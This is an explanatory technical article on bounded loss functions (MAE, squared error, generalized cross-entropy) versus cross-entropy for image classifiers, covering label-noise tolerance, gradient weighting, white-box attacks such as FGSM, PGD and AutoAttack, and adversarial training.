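# Bounded loss functions versus cross-entropy for the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

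## Classifiers, losses and white-box attacks

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes such as "cat", "truck" or "frog". Developers train it on labelled images by adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. Most developers use cross-entropy, a loss with no upper limit. Researchers have also designed bounded losses, which cannot exceed a fixed limit, mainly to reduce the damage from wrong labels in the training data. Some researchers report that classifiers trained with these losses also make fewer mistakes when somebody deliberately alters an image to fool them.

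### From logits to a loss

For every image the network's last layer produces one real number per class, the logit. With $K$ classes the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Adding the same constant to all logits changes nothing. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the chosen class as it was but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, a property that matters later for attacks. Most of what follows depends on a single one of these outputs: the true-class probability $p$, which is the softmax output for the labelled class $y$. (If the label is wrong, $p$ still follows the label.)

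Accuracy is a poor training target because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no decisions, and so doesn't show which way to move them. Training instead uses a loss, a substitute for accuracy that varies smoothly with the weights. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the average loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

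Cross-entropy is the loss

$$-\log p = -z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

As Jana and Ghosh (2026) point out in *rSDNet*, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. This is efficient when the labels are right. The loss is 0 at $p = 1$, 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.61 at $p = 0.01$. Every tenfold fall in $p$ adds 2.30, and since softmax can bring $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, the loss has no upper bound. An image with $p = 0.0001$ adds as much to the total as about 900 images with $p = 0.99$.

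A loss is bounded if it cannot exceed some fixed value, however wrong the prediction. The simplest example is the mean absolute error (MAE), which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. If the classifier gives the labelled class probability $p$, that class contributes $1-p$ and the other classes together contribute another $1-p$, so the MAE equals $2(1-p)$ and never exceeds 2. An image with $p = 0.0001$ therefore adds about as much to the total loss as 100 images with $p = 0.99$. The generalized cross-entropy or Lq loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, lies between cross-entropy and the MAE in shape and is bounded by $1/q$.

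The literature on wrong labels also uses "bounded" to mean that the loss summed over all possible labels stays between two constants, as in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023). Below, "bounded" always means that the loss itself has an upper limit.

### Adversarial images and the attacker's budget

An adversarial image is an image changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. For example, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel of a panda photograph by an imperceptible 0.007, and GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon.

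Any claim about resistance to such images needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change the image. In most of the work discussed here, it applies to each pixel value separately. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to about 3% of the range. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. Researchers choose these limits so that the correct class of the image stays the same.

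In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, defend this assumption as realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original model.

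Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the classifier still gets right. A better attack might succeed on some of these images, so the measured figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Certification methods prove a lower limit, though it is often far below the true value. A classifier trained with one loss may therefore score higher than a classifier trained with another because it is more robust, or only because the attack missed more of its vulnerable images.

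### FGSM and PGD

Gradient attacks reverse the logic of training. The weights now stay fixed, and the attacker changes the pixels so as to make the loss $L$ as large as possible within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the weights. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. The size of the gradient is ignored because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a small gradient can change by the full $\epsilon$.

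FGSM is based on how linear functions respond to small changes. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a budget of 8/255 can move such a sum by about 96 times the average weight, even though each change is invisible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

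A deep network is only roughly linear, and over the whole budget the first gradient may point the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and repeatedly takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in the sign direction. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, more than enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit.

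To check how good PGD's results were, Madry et al. restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was a reasonable inference for the networks they examined, but it has not held for every classifier proposed since.

### The margin loss and AutoAttack

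One weakness lies in the loss that the attack climbs. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the pixels almost vanishes when $p$ is close to 1, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. This is one route to gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads or starves the attack although adversarial images exist. Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one. They preferred to work on the logits, before softmax flattens them. In the form that later attacks use, their margin loss is

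$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

that is, the best wrong logit minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong, so it measures exactly what the attacker wants to change.

In their original experiments, they searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign an image to a chosen class. On MNIST, with a randomly chosen target class, attacks using cross-entropy and the margin loss succeeded every time, but the average Euclidean size of the change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. The margin attack also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

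The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. They then assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

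- APGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, also with nine target classes, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and relies on up to 5,000 queries to the model.

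An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% against all four attacks. AutoAttack's figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

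### Adversarial training

The most durable defence has been to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$ in any pixel value, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. The formula uses the same loss $L$ for both the attack and the training, so someone who replaces cross-entropy with a bounded loss has to decide whether to replace it in both.

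The inner attack has to be strong. The following accuracies, in percent, come from a later version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The first figure in each pair is for an ordinary residual network, and the second is for one with layers ten times as wide.

| Images used in training | Tested on original images | Tested with FGSM | Tested with PGD |
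|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 / 95.2 | 27.5 / 32.7 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| FGSM | 87.4 / 90.3 | 90.9 / 95.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 79.4 / 87.3 | 51.7 / 56.1 | 43.7 / 45.8 |

PGD fooled both FGSM-trained networks on every test image, although they looked almost fully robust when tested with FGSM alone. They even classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than untouched ones, which should arouse suspicion. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, and that the network overfits to that set without learning to resist any others.

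These numbers are no longer a benchmark. With AutoAttack, Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%, while the best model in their 2020 comparison, which had extra training data, reached 59.53%. The method also lowered the wide network's accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points, as the table shows. Long adversarial training also leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it still rises on training images.

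### Two meanings of robustness

Papers on bounded losses use the word "robust" for two properties. One is noise tolerance, which concerns wrong labels in the training data. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a loss is noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises the expected loss is the same with noisy labels as with correct ones. The MAE meets a sufficient condition for this, but cross-entropy does not. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), when labelling errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the guarantee holds for any error rate below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this limit is 90%. The guarantee describes the ideal minimiser, which training may never reach. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) repeats the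 common finding that the MAE is hard to optimise.

The other property is resistance to attacked inputs, which robust accuracy measures. Here the labels are correct but the pixels have been altered, usually after training has ended. The attacker searches for the most damaging change, whereas labelling errors in the standard theory are random. The definition of noise tolerance does not cover perturbed images, so a classifier could learn perfectly from a badly labelled data set and still mistake a perturbed image of a panda for a gibbon.

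Researchers have mostly studied wrong labels and adversarially altered images separately. Jana and Ghosh treat them as contamination of the outputs and inputs, respectively, and ask whether a single training loss can handle both. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (Majumdar, Deo and colleagues, 2026) studies the same family of losses and also presents a limit on the influence of any one observation as protection against both kinds of contamination. The analogy is most plausible in adversarial training, where attacked images are part of the training data and a cap on influence can limit their effect on the weights. In ordinary training the network sees no attacked images, so the cap has none to act on, and the analogy does not by itself explain why a loss built to tolerate wrong labels should help a classifier resist altered images.

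## How a cap on the loss changes what each training image contributes

Training uses only the gradient of the loss, so a cap affects training only by changing the gradient. If the loss rose by at least a fixed amount $c$ every time the logit of the labelled class fell by one, it would rise by at least $cn$ after $n$ such steps and eventually exceed any cap. A bounded loss must therefore flatten out for images that the network gets badly wrong, so these images have almost no effect on the weights.

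### Gradients with respect to the logits

An image influences the network's parameters only through its logits. The training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit and passes these derivatives, which together form a gradient, back through the layers. If they are all zero, the image doesn't change the parameters. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the size of this gradient as the image's weight in training.

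The softmax derivatives come first. If the logit of the labelled class $y$ or of another class $j$ rises slightly, the true-class probability $p$ changes at the rates

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_y} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j} = -p\,p_j$$

The slope of cross-entropy with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. Multiplying by the softmax derivatives gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_y} = p-1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

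Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to the true-class logit never exceeds 1 in size, because the factor $1/p$ from the logarithm cancels the $p$ from softmax, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class. The gradient comes closest to 1 in size when $p$ is near zero, so confidently misclassified images contribute the largest gradients.

For the loss $1-p$, which is half the MAE, the slope with respect to $p$ is simply $-1$, and nothing cancels the softmax factor:

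$$\frac{\partial(1-p)}{\partial z_y} = p(p-1), \qquad \frac{\partial(1-p)}{\partial z_j} = p\,p_j$$

Every component is the cross-entropy component multiplied by $p$. The gradient points the same way but is shorter, and for a confidently misclassified image it almost disappears. (The Lq loss multiplies by $p^q$ instead.)

Because the probabilities come from a softmax, the size of the MAE's gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends, so the MAE gives the most weight to images whose classification is uncertain. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) had concluded in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that the MAE treats every sample equally, because its slope with respect to $p$ is constant, whereas that of cross-entropy is $-1/p$. Wang and colleagues objected that the network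 adjusts logits, not probabilities.

The squared error adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the one-hot label:

$$S = (1-p)^2 + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j^2$$

Its maximum is 2, which it approaches when the network puts all its confidence in one wrong class. Applying the softmax derivatives to every term gives a compact result for the true-class logit:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_y} = -2p\,S$$

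Since $S$ is at most 2, the size of this gradient is at most $4p$, and it too vanishes as $p$ goes to zero. Unlike $1-p$, the squared error also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, so its gradient does not always point in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient.

Janocha and Czarnecki (2017), in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, prove this vanishing for both the absolute and the squared error, and suggest that it explains why networks trained with them learn slowly. According to *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021), squared error on probabilities was the original loss for backpropagation in 1986, and Baum and Wilczek introduced cross-entropy two years later to deal with its weak gradients. Bounded losses deliberately make some gradients weak again.

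The ramp loss comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that gives each example a single score. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the score with its sign set so that positive values are correct. The standard hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and otherwise grows in a straight line without limit. The ramp loss cuts that line off. In the notation of *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019), it is

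$$R_s(m) = \max(0, 1-m) - \max(0, s-m), \qquad s \le 0$$

Below $m = s$ the two terms rise at the same rate, so their difference stays at $1-s$. The slope is therefore $-1$ between $s$ and 1, and zero everywhere else. In a two-class network, the margin is the labelled logit minus the other one. With $s=-1$, only images with $p$ between about 0.27 and 0.73 contribute to the gradient, all with equal weight. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* also uses this loss in experiments with attacked images.

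### Which images steer training

The table gives the loss, then the size of its gradient with respect to the true-class logit. The squared-error figures are for the case where a single wrong class has all the remaining probability. If nine wrong classes shared it evenly, both figures would be five ninths as large.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy: loss / gradient | $1-p$: loss / gradient | Squared error: loss / gradient |
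|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.010 | 1.96 / 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.090 | 1.62 / 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.250 | 0.50 / 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.090 | 0.02 / 0.036 |

Comparisons are mainly meaningful within a column, because multiplying a loss by a constant has the same effect in plain gradient descent as multiplying the step size by that constant. Under cross-entropy, an image at $p=0.01$ has about twice the pull of one at 0.5 and ten times the pull of one at 0.9. Under $1-p$, it has about 1/25 the pull of the image at 0.5. Images at 0.1 and 0.9 then have the same pull, although the network gets the first badly wrong and the second comfortably right. Squared error falls between the two losses, with its greatest pull at $p=1/3$ under the assumption above.

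A bounded loss can be high while its gradient is weak. At $p = 0.01$, both bounded losses are almost at their maximum and their gradients are close to zero.

Suppose a batch has 100 images, 90 of them at $p=0.9$ and ten at $p=0.01$. The ten misclassified images supply 52% of the summed gradient sizes under cross-entropy, 11% under squared error and 1.2% under $1-p$. (The gradients themselves partly cancel, so these are not shares of the final step.) If the ten have wrong labels, using $1-p$ keeps the network from adjusting to fit them.

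Janocha and Czarnecki explain the difference another way. If a program drew a label at random from the softmax probabilities, $1-p$ would be its chance of drawing the wrong one. Minimising the average of $1-p$ therefore minimises the expected number of errors, to which each image adds at most one, however badly the model classifies it. Minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood, which maximises the product of all the $p$ values, and a single value near zero greatly reduces that product.

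To test whether capping the loss also helps with disturbed images, researchers trained classifiers on MNIST, added random Gaussian noise to the training images, and recorded how fast accuracy fell as the noise grew. Networks trained with absolute or squared error held up very well, and better than with cross-entropy. This is encouraging, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, because random changes largely cancel inside the network.

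### The symmetry condition

The gradients explain why a bounded loss gives a mislabelled image little influence. They do not guarantee that the resulting classifier will be the right one. That guarantee depends on a stronger property, which Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, identified for two classes and *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* extended to any number. A loss $L$ is symmetric if, for every image and every classifier, the losses for all $K$ possible labels add up to the same constant:

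$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} L(f(x), i) = C$$

The loss $1-p$ passes at once. The probabilities add up to 1, so the $K$ values of $1-p_i$ add up to $K-1$. (For the full MAE the constant is $2K-2$.)

Suppose now that a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and that the errors fall evenly on the other $K-1$ classes. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the expected loss under noisy labelling is

$$(1-\eta)(1-p_y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq y}(1-p_i)$$

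By symmetry, the sum over the wrong classes equals $(K-1)-(1-p_y)$. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$\eta + \Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)(1-p_y)$$

This is a constant plus a multiple of the loss with the correct label. The multiple is positive when $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the limit given earlier. The classifier with the lowest average loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on noisy ones, which completes the proof. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the expected loss is $0.4 + 0.56(1-p_y)$. The noise reduces the differences between classifiers' expected losses by almost half without changing their order. At 90% wrong labels, the multiple is zero and the labels contain no information.

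The substitution doesn't work for cross-entropy, because $-\sum_i \log p_i$ is not constant. With ten classes, this sum is 23.0 if all probabilities are equal and 62.2 if one class has probability 0.991 and the others have 0.001 each, and it goes to infinity as any probability goes to zero. Noisy labels therefore add a penalty for confidence. At 40% noise, the expected cross-entropy of an image is lowest when the correct class has probability 0.6 and the others have 0.044 each, whereas with correct labels it is lowest when the correct class has probability 1.

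The correct class still ranks highest, so a network that reached this ideal for every image would classify them all correctly. In practice, cross-entropy has two problems. First, a model that cannot fit every image must trade off some against others, and changing the loss changes that trade-off. Ghosh and colleagues cite counterexamples in which errors, even when evenly spread, make the classifier that minimises cross-entropy worse. Second, a training set normally has one label per image, not an average over many, and a large network can memorise that label.

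Symmetry also has a drawback, because the model's outputs stop being useful as measures of confidence. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) derives the ideal output under a symmetric loss for two classes, which depends only on which class is more likely. With the loss $1-p$ and more than two classes, the best output likewise puts all the probability on the most common label, whether 51% or 99% of annotators would choose it.

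The conditions for exact tolerance in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* also depend on the kind of noise. If the error rate varies from image to image, or if some classes are confused more often than others, the theorem requires the best classifier to reach zero loss on correct labels. When some classes are confused more often, the correct label must also be more common than any particular wrong one.

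### Bounded but not symmetric

The two properties are easy to run together because the MAE has both. A symmetric loss that is never negative must be bounded, since no single term can exceed the total $C$. The reverse does not hold, and squared error is the standard example. Its sum over all labels is

$$K\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2 + K - 2$$

With ten classes, the sum is 9 when all the probabilities are equal and 18 when one class has probability 1. It is bounded but not constant, so the proof above does not apply.

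Whether the ramp loss is symmetric depends on its ceiling, which *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) allows to be any finite value of 1 or more. With a ceiling of 2 ($s=-1$), the losses for the two labels add up to 2 at every score, so the loss is symmetric and has the guarantee. With a ceiling of 1, they add up to 2 at a score of zero but only to 1 at a score of 2, so the loss is still bounded but lacks the guarantee.

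In practice, it is sometimes enough for the loss to be bounded. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* reports the following accuracies, in percent, on test data with correct labels. The wrong labels in training were spread evenly, and Newswire is a set of news articles in 46 classes.

| Data and loss | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 |
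| CIFAR-10, MAE | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 80.7 | 70.3 | 52.6 |
| Newswire, cross-entropy | 78.4 | 69.1 | 46.7 |
| Newswire, MAE | 80.8 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Newswire, squared error | 79.2 | 66.3 | 40.8 |

On CIFAR-10, squared error matches the MAE, but on Newswire it does worse than cross-entropy when some labels are wrong. The paper's summary places squared error between the MAE and cross-entropy, which is fair for some of its data sets but not for Newswire. A cap alone therefore does not reliably protect even against wrong labels, the problem these losses were designed for.

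A loss can also be made symmetric by construction. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) divides the cross-entropy for the given label by the sum of the cross-entropies for all labels, so that the results for all labels always add up to 1. However, the network can lower this loss by increasing the denominator, without learning anything about the labelled class. With ten classes at 0.1 each, the normalised loss is 0.10. If the labelled class stays at 0.1 while one wrong class rises to 0.892 and the other eight fall to 0.001, the loss drops to 0.04, although the network has gone from undecided to confidently wrong. The paper attributes the underfitting of normalised cross-entropy to such effects.

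### Hard images and wrong labels

The loss $1-p$ depends only on $p$. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" may have $p=0.01$, and so may a picture of a dog half hidden behind a sofa. In both cases, the gradient under $1-p$ is a hundredth of what it is under cross-entropy. The designer wanted this for the mislabelled cat, but the network still has something to learn from the hidden dog. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore call cross-entropy's emphasis on difficult images desirable when the labels are clean, and a cause of overfitting when they are not. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) likewise note in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* that training with a bounded loss may treat legitimate examples as outliers and leave no gradient to correct them.

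Wang and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and measured how much of the correctly and wrongly labelled training data it fitted. With cross-entropy, the network fitted 96.2% of the correct labels and 75.0% of the wrong ones. With MAE, it fitted only 8.1% of the wrong labels, but also only 74.3% of the correct ones. Its accuracy on test images was only slightly higher with MAE, at 66.9% compared with 63.3% for cross-entropy.

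The MAE can separate correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones because networks learn them at different rates. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) found that $p$ rises faster for correctly labelled images, probably because their gradients point in similar directions. Under the MAE, an image gains weight as $p$ rises to 0.5, which speeds up learning further, while a mislabelled image falls behind and loses weight. On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread label errors, the average correctly labelled image had more than three times the weight of a mislabelled one under the MAE, compared with less than 0.8 times under cross-entropy. But a hard image with a correct label can also fall behind and lose weight, and with many classes nearly every image starts with a small $p$, so training with the MAE is slow overall.

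The advantage can also fade during training. Once the network has learned the correctly labelled images, their $p$ is close to 1 and their weight under the MAE is close to zero, so the mislabelled images contribute most of the remaining gradient. When Ou and Zhang trained on MNIST for much longer than usual at a constant learning rate, the network trained with the MAE eventually overfitted the wrong labels. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the ideal minimiser. With cross-entropy, changing the learning rate alone made training look robust.

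Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the relative weight of different images matters more than whether the loss has a ceiling. They kept the MAE's emphasis on undecided images but sharpened it, making the weight proportional to $e^{8p(1-p)}$. An image at $p=0.5$ then has 7.4 times the weight of one near $p=0$, whose weight no longer vanishes. The resulting loss is neither bounded nor symmetric, yet in the same experiment a network trained with it fitted 93.1% of the correct labels and only 6.5% of the wrong ones, and reached 81.5% accuracy on test images.

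Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss, by contrast, is constant wherever $p$ is at or below a threshold, which they set to 0.5, so every image below the threshold has a gradient of exactly zero. They note that most images in a ten-class problem are below it when training begins, so applying the loss from the start would discard most of the data. An image below the threshold, whether hard or mislabelled, can contribute to training again only if updates from other images raise its $p$ above the threshold.

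## What the exponent q controls

Cross-entropy gives a badly misclassified image almost full weight in training, while the MAE gives it almost none. Zhang and Sabuncu designed the Lq loss so that the exponent $q$ can set the weight anywhere in between. Raising $q$ makes training less sensitive to wrong labels, but it also slows learning, and with many classes the network may learn very little.

### From cross-entropy to the MAE

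For any $q$ above 0 and up to 1, the loss is

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

At $q=1$ this is simply $1-p$, half the MAE. At $q=0$ the formula gives 0/0, so cross-entropy appears only as a limit. Zhang and Sabuncu find it with L'Hôpital's rule. Writing $p^q$ as $e^{q\log p}$ and expanding it as a power series gives the same answer, along with the size of the error:

$$L_q(p) = -\log p - \frac{q}{2}(\log p)^2 - \dots$$

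Every term after the first contains $q$ and vanishes as $q$ goes to zero, which leaves cross-entropy. The gap between the two losses also grows as $p$ falls. With $q=0.1$, the Lq loss is 3% below cross-entropy at $p=0.5$ and 20% below it at $p=0.01$ (3.69 against 4.61).

Since $p^q$ is never negative, the loss never exceeds $1/q$, which is 1.43 at $q=0.7$ and 10 at $q=0.1$. A small $q$ makes this cap almost irrelevant in practice. The loss comes within 10% of the cap when $p^q$ falls to 0.1, which happens at $p=0.037$ if $q=0.7$, but only at $p=10^{-10}$ if $q=0.1$.

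The slope of the loss with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, which equals $p^q$ times the cross-entropy slope $-1/p$. By the chain rule, the same factor carries over to the gradient with respect to anything that influences $p$, whether weights, logits or pixels:

$$\nabla L_q = p^q\,\nabla(-\log p)$$

The exponent therefore changes the length of an image's gradient but not its direction. At $q=0.7$, an image with $p=0.01$ has a loss of 1.37, compared with 4.61 under cross-entropy. Its gradient is 0.04 times as long as under cross-entropy and four times as long as under $1-p$. The table gives the factor $p^q$ for several exponents.

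| $p$ | $q=0.3$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.7$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The exponent matters mainly for images that the network gets wrong. The gradient with respect to the true-class logit has size $p^q(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=q/(1+q)$. Images near $p=0.41$ therefore have the most influence at $q=0.7$, and images near $p=0.5$ have the most at $q=1$. In the earlier 100-image example, the ten misclassified images supply 52% of the summed gradient sizes under cross-entropy, 22% at $q=0.3$, 4.5% at $q=0.7$, and 1.2% under $1-p$.

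### How noise tolerance depends on q

A symmetric loss, whose values for all possible labels add up to a constant, is exactly noise-tolerant when labelling errors are spread evenly. The Lq loss is symmetric only at $q=1$. For smaller exponents, Zhang and Sabuncu prove that the sum can vary only within fixed limits:

$$\frac{K-K^{1-q}}{q} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} L_q(p_i) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{q}$$

The loss summed over all $K$ classes is smallest when the classes have equal probability and largest when one class has probability 1. The difference between the largest and smallest sums is $(K^{1-q}-1)/q$.

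The gap leads directly to a guarantee. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, with $\eta$ below $(K-1)/K$. As in the proof for symmetric losses, the expected loss with noisy labels is a positive multiple of the loss with correct labels, plus $\eta/(K-1)$ times the sum over all labels. That sum can differ between two classifiers by no more than the gap. Let $R$ be the average Lq loss on correct labels, $f^*$ the classifier that minimises it, and $\hat f$ the classifier that minimises the loss on noisy labels. Then

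$$0 \;\le\; R(\hat f) - R(f^*) \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,(K^{1-q}-1)}{q\,(K-1-\eta K)}$$

The table below gives the limits for ten classes. Its last column shows the most that training on 40% wrong labels can add to the average loss on correct labels.

| $q$ | Smallest sum | Largest sum | Gap | Maximum added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.6 | 90.0 | 69.4 | 5.55 |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 1.07 |
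| 0.5 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 4.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of this improvement comes from the falling cap $1/q$, which shrinks all the numbers. Measured in multiples of the cap, the gap still falls from 6.9 at $q=0.1$ to 0.26 at $q=0.9$.

The theorem limits the added loss, but users of a classifier care about its error rate. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves bounds that connect the two. If the average loss is $\varepsilon$ above its minimum, and the network is flexible enough for a further term to vanish, the error rate exceeds its own minimum by at most $\sqrt{2K^q\varepsilon}$ for $q$ below 1. The exact formula is somewhat tighter. Applied to the last column of the table, it guarantees only that the error rate is within 72 percentage points of the best possible at $q=0.7$, and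 within 25 points at $q=0.9$. These are worst cases, and the actual increase in error is usually far smaller, but only experiments can justify an exponent like 0.7.

Zhang and Sabuncu also cover label errors that are more common between some classes than others. They assume that a perfect classifier exists and that the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. The resulting bound limits only the loss on noisy labels, and it is loose because even with no wrong labels, it allows a difference as large as the whole gap.

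### Why many classes slow learning down

With 100 classes instead of 10, the maximum added loss at $q=0.7$ and 40% noise falls from 0.11 to 0.03, because each wrong class receives a smaller share of the errors. The theorem therefore makes problems with many classes look easier, although in practice they are much harder to train on.

Before training, the network gives every class roughly the same probability, so $p$ is about $1/K$ and the weight $p^q$ is about $K^{-q}$. At $q=0.7$, every image starts with a weight of about 0.2 with ten classes and 0.04 with 100. At $q=1$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.01. Ou and Zhang make a more careful estimate by treating the initial logits as draws from a standard normal distribution. Their estimate implies a typical $p$ of about 0.07 for ten classes and 0.006 for 100, so the real weights are even smaller.

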